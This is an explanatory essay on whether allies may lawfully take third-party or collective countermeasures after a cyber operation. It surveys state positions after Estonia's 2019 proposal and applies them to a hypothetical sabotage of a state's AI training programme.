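On 29 May 2019 Kersti Kaljulaid, then Estonia's president, told a NATO cyber defence conference that "states which are not directly injured may apply countermeasures" to support the victim of a cyber operation. She presented this as a position Estonia was promoting, and Delerue reads that wording as a call to change the law. In 2021 Estonia went further and said that states could already take countermeasures individually or together.

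For three weeks in 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic, and Estonia accused Russia. The attacks were probably not serious enough to count as an armed attack, so Estonia could not rely on NATO's promise of collective self-defence, and it had no clear right to ask an ally to take countermeasures.

Ten other governments have since commented. The table groups all eleven by their position as of June 2025.

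| State | Third-party countermeasures | Collective countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, Ireland | Allowed | Allowed |
| Austria, Colombia, Poland | Allowed | No stated view |
| Estonia | No stated view | Allowed, since its 2021 statement |
| New Zealand | No stated view | Open to the idea in limited circumstances |
| Denmark | Sees a case for them | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Unclear |
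| Canada, France | No stated view | Not allowed |

Delerue counts six states as clearly in favour of some form of collective countermeasures: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Only Costa Rica, Estonia and Ireland would let an ally act at the victim's request when the duty breached was owed to the victim alone. Ireland's support is less certain than it looks, because it treats "third party or collective countermeasures" together and has in mind mainly breaches of peremptory norms. Costa Rica says clearly that a third state may act on request, while Estonia covers the point in half a sentence.

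The other 22 states in the survey did not address the question. Of the eleven that did, seven belong to the UN's group of Western European and other states, and none are from Africa or Asia. Delerue concludes that no approach has become generally accepted, and that some of the statements are too vague to show what their governments accept as law. This is hard to dispute, since even if all six meant the same thing, they would be about three per cent of the UN's members.

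### Is there a good case for changing the rule?

Supporters of letting allies help usually begin with the inequality between states. Canada, Ireland and New Zealand all mention that some victims lack the means to respond. Supporters of the strict reading worry that countermeasures favour strong states, and Estonia's proposal would give weak states a way to get help from stronger ones.

It might also give strong states more disputes to join. A powerful government that wanted to slow F down could encourage A to ask for help, then run the operation to suit its own priorities. Canada guards against this in ordinary assistance by insisting that the injured state decides how to respond. Any right to take collective countermeasures would need at least the same safeguard, and A would have to be able to withdraw its request as soon as B paid.

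The other argument compares countermeasures with self-defence. A state may ask its allies to fight for it after an armed attack, so it seems odd that it may not ask them to disable a server after something less serious. The present rule could also add to the temptation, which Schmitt described, to call a cyber operation an armed attack. But the law may have good reason to treat the cases differently. A state under armed attack may not survive long enough to settle the dispute by other means, whereas A can survive a three-month delay to its AI programme. Keeping A's allies out also reduces the risk that a dispute over a training run will spread to other countries.

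Delerue observes that governments have generally not discussed such risks in their statements. Until more do, the case for a new rule rests mainly on the victim's needs.

### Which of B's attacks an ally could answer

If B physically wrecks A's servers and this counts as force, an ally of A can argue for third-party countermeasures, because the ban on force protects all states. Poland and Ireland would probably be the easiest to persuade. Austria also accepts such measures in principle, but says that cyber activities will rarely breach a duty owed to everyone, and that when they do, proportionality would considerably limit the response.

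The corrupted training run, by contrast, seems at most to breach duties that B owes to A, such as respect for A's sovereignty. An ally could disable F's computers only if international law allows collective countermeasures, and most of the available evidence suggests that it does not yet. If B merely copied the weights, it may not have breached any duty, and then neither A nor an ally could take countermeasures.

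An ally might be injured in its own right. If it helped to pay for A's programme and ran part of the computation on its own territory, B's attack may have damaged its systems too. It could then take countermeasures for its own injury. If A, B and ten other states had signed a treaty not to sabotage one another's AI research, to protect an interest they all shared, the ten would also have a claim of their own when B attacked A. They would still have to show that this claim allowed them to take countermeasures.

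### Help that needs no new right

An ally can help A without taking countermeasures. It can impose lawful export restrictions on F as retorsion, and it can help A prepare its own response. Canada, which does not think the law permits collective cyber countermeasures, still accepts that a state may provide help on request when the victim lacks technical or legal expertise.

The legal limit on allies' help comes mainly from Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility. A state that helps another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. If A's countermeasure meets all the conditions, A commits no wrongful act, so Article 16 does not make an ally responsible for helping. The ally could then analyse the corrupted data, train A's operators or give A a tool for interrupting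 F's computing.

The ally's conduct must still be lawful, because A's excuse covers only A. Telling A about a flaw in software that F uses is probably lawful, but many governments think that breaking into F's network to look for the flaw would breach the ally's duty to B. The ally also needs to be confident in A's evidence. If A has blamed the wrong state, A's response is unlawful, and an ally that knew the evidence was weak may share responsibility.

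Lending people is more complicated than lending tools. Under Article 6, if an ally places a government unit at A's disposal and the unit exercises A's governmental authority, the unit's conduct counts as A's. The unit would normally have to work under A's exclusive direction. A team that takes orders from A's commanders might qualify, but one that needs approval from its own capital for each step would not. Delerue notes that governments have said very little about either form of help in their cyber positions, although together they could meet much of the need that Estonia described.

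Even if collective countermeasures became lawful, A and its allies would have to coordinate them. Kaljulaid accepted that they must be proportionate, but that requirement would do little to limit the total damage if each state compared only its own operation with A's $400 million loss. Four states that each caused F $300 million of damage would together cause $1.2 billion, three times A's loss. They would need to agree on a combined limit before they started, and all four would have to stop when B paid.
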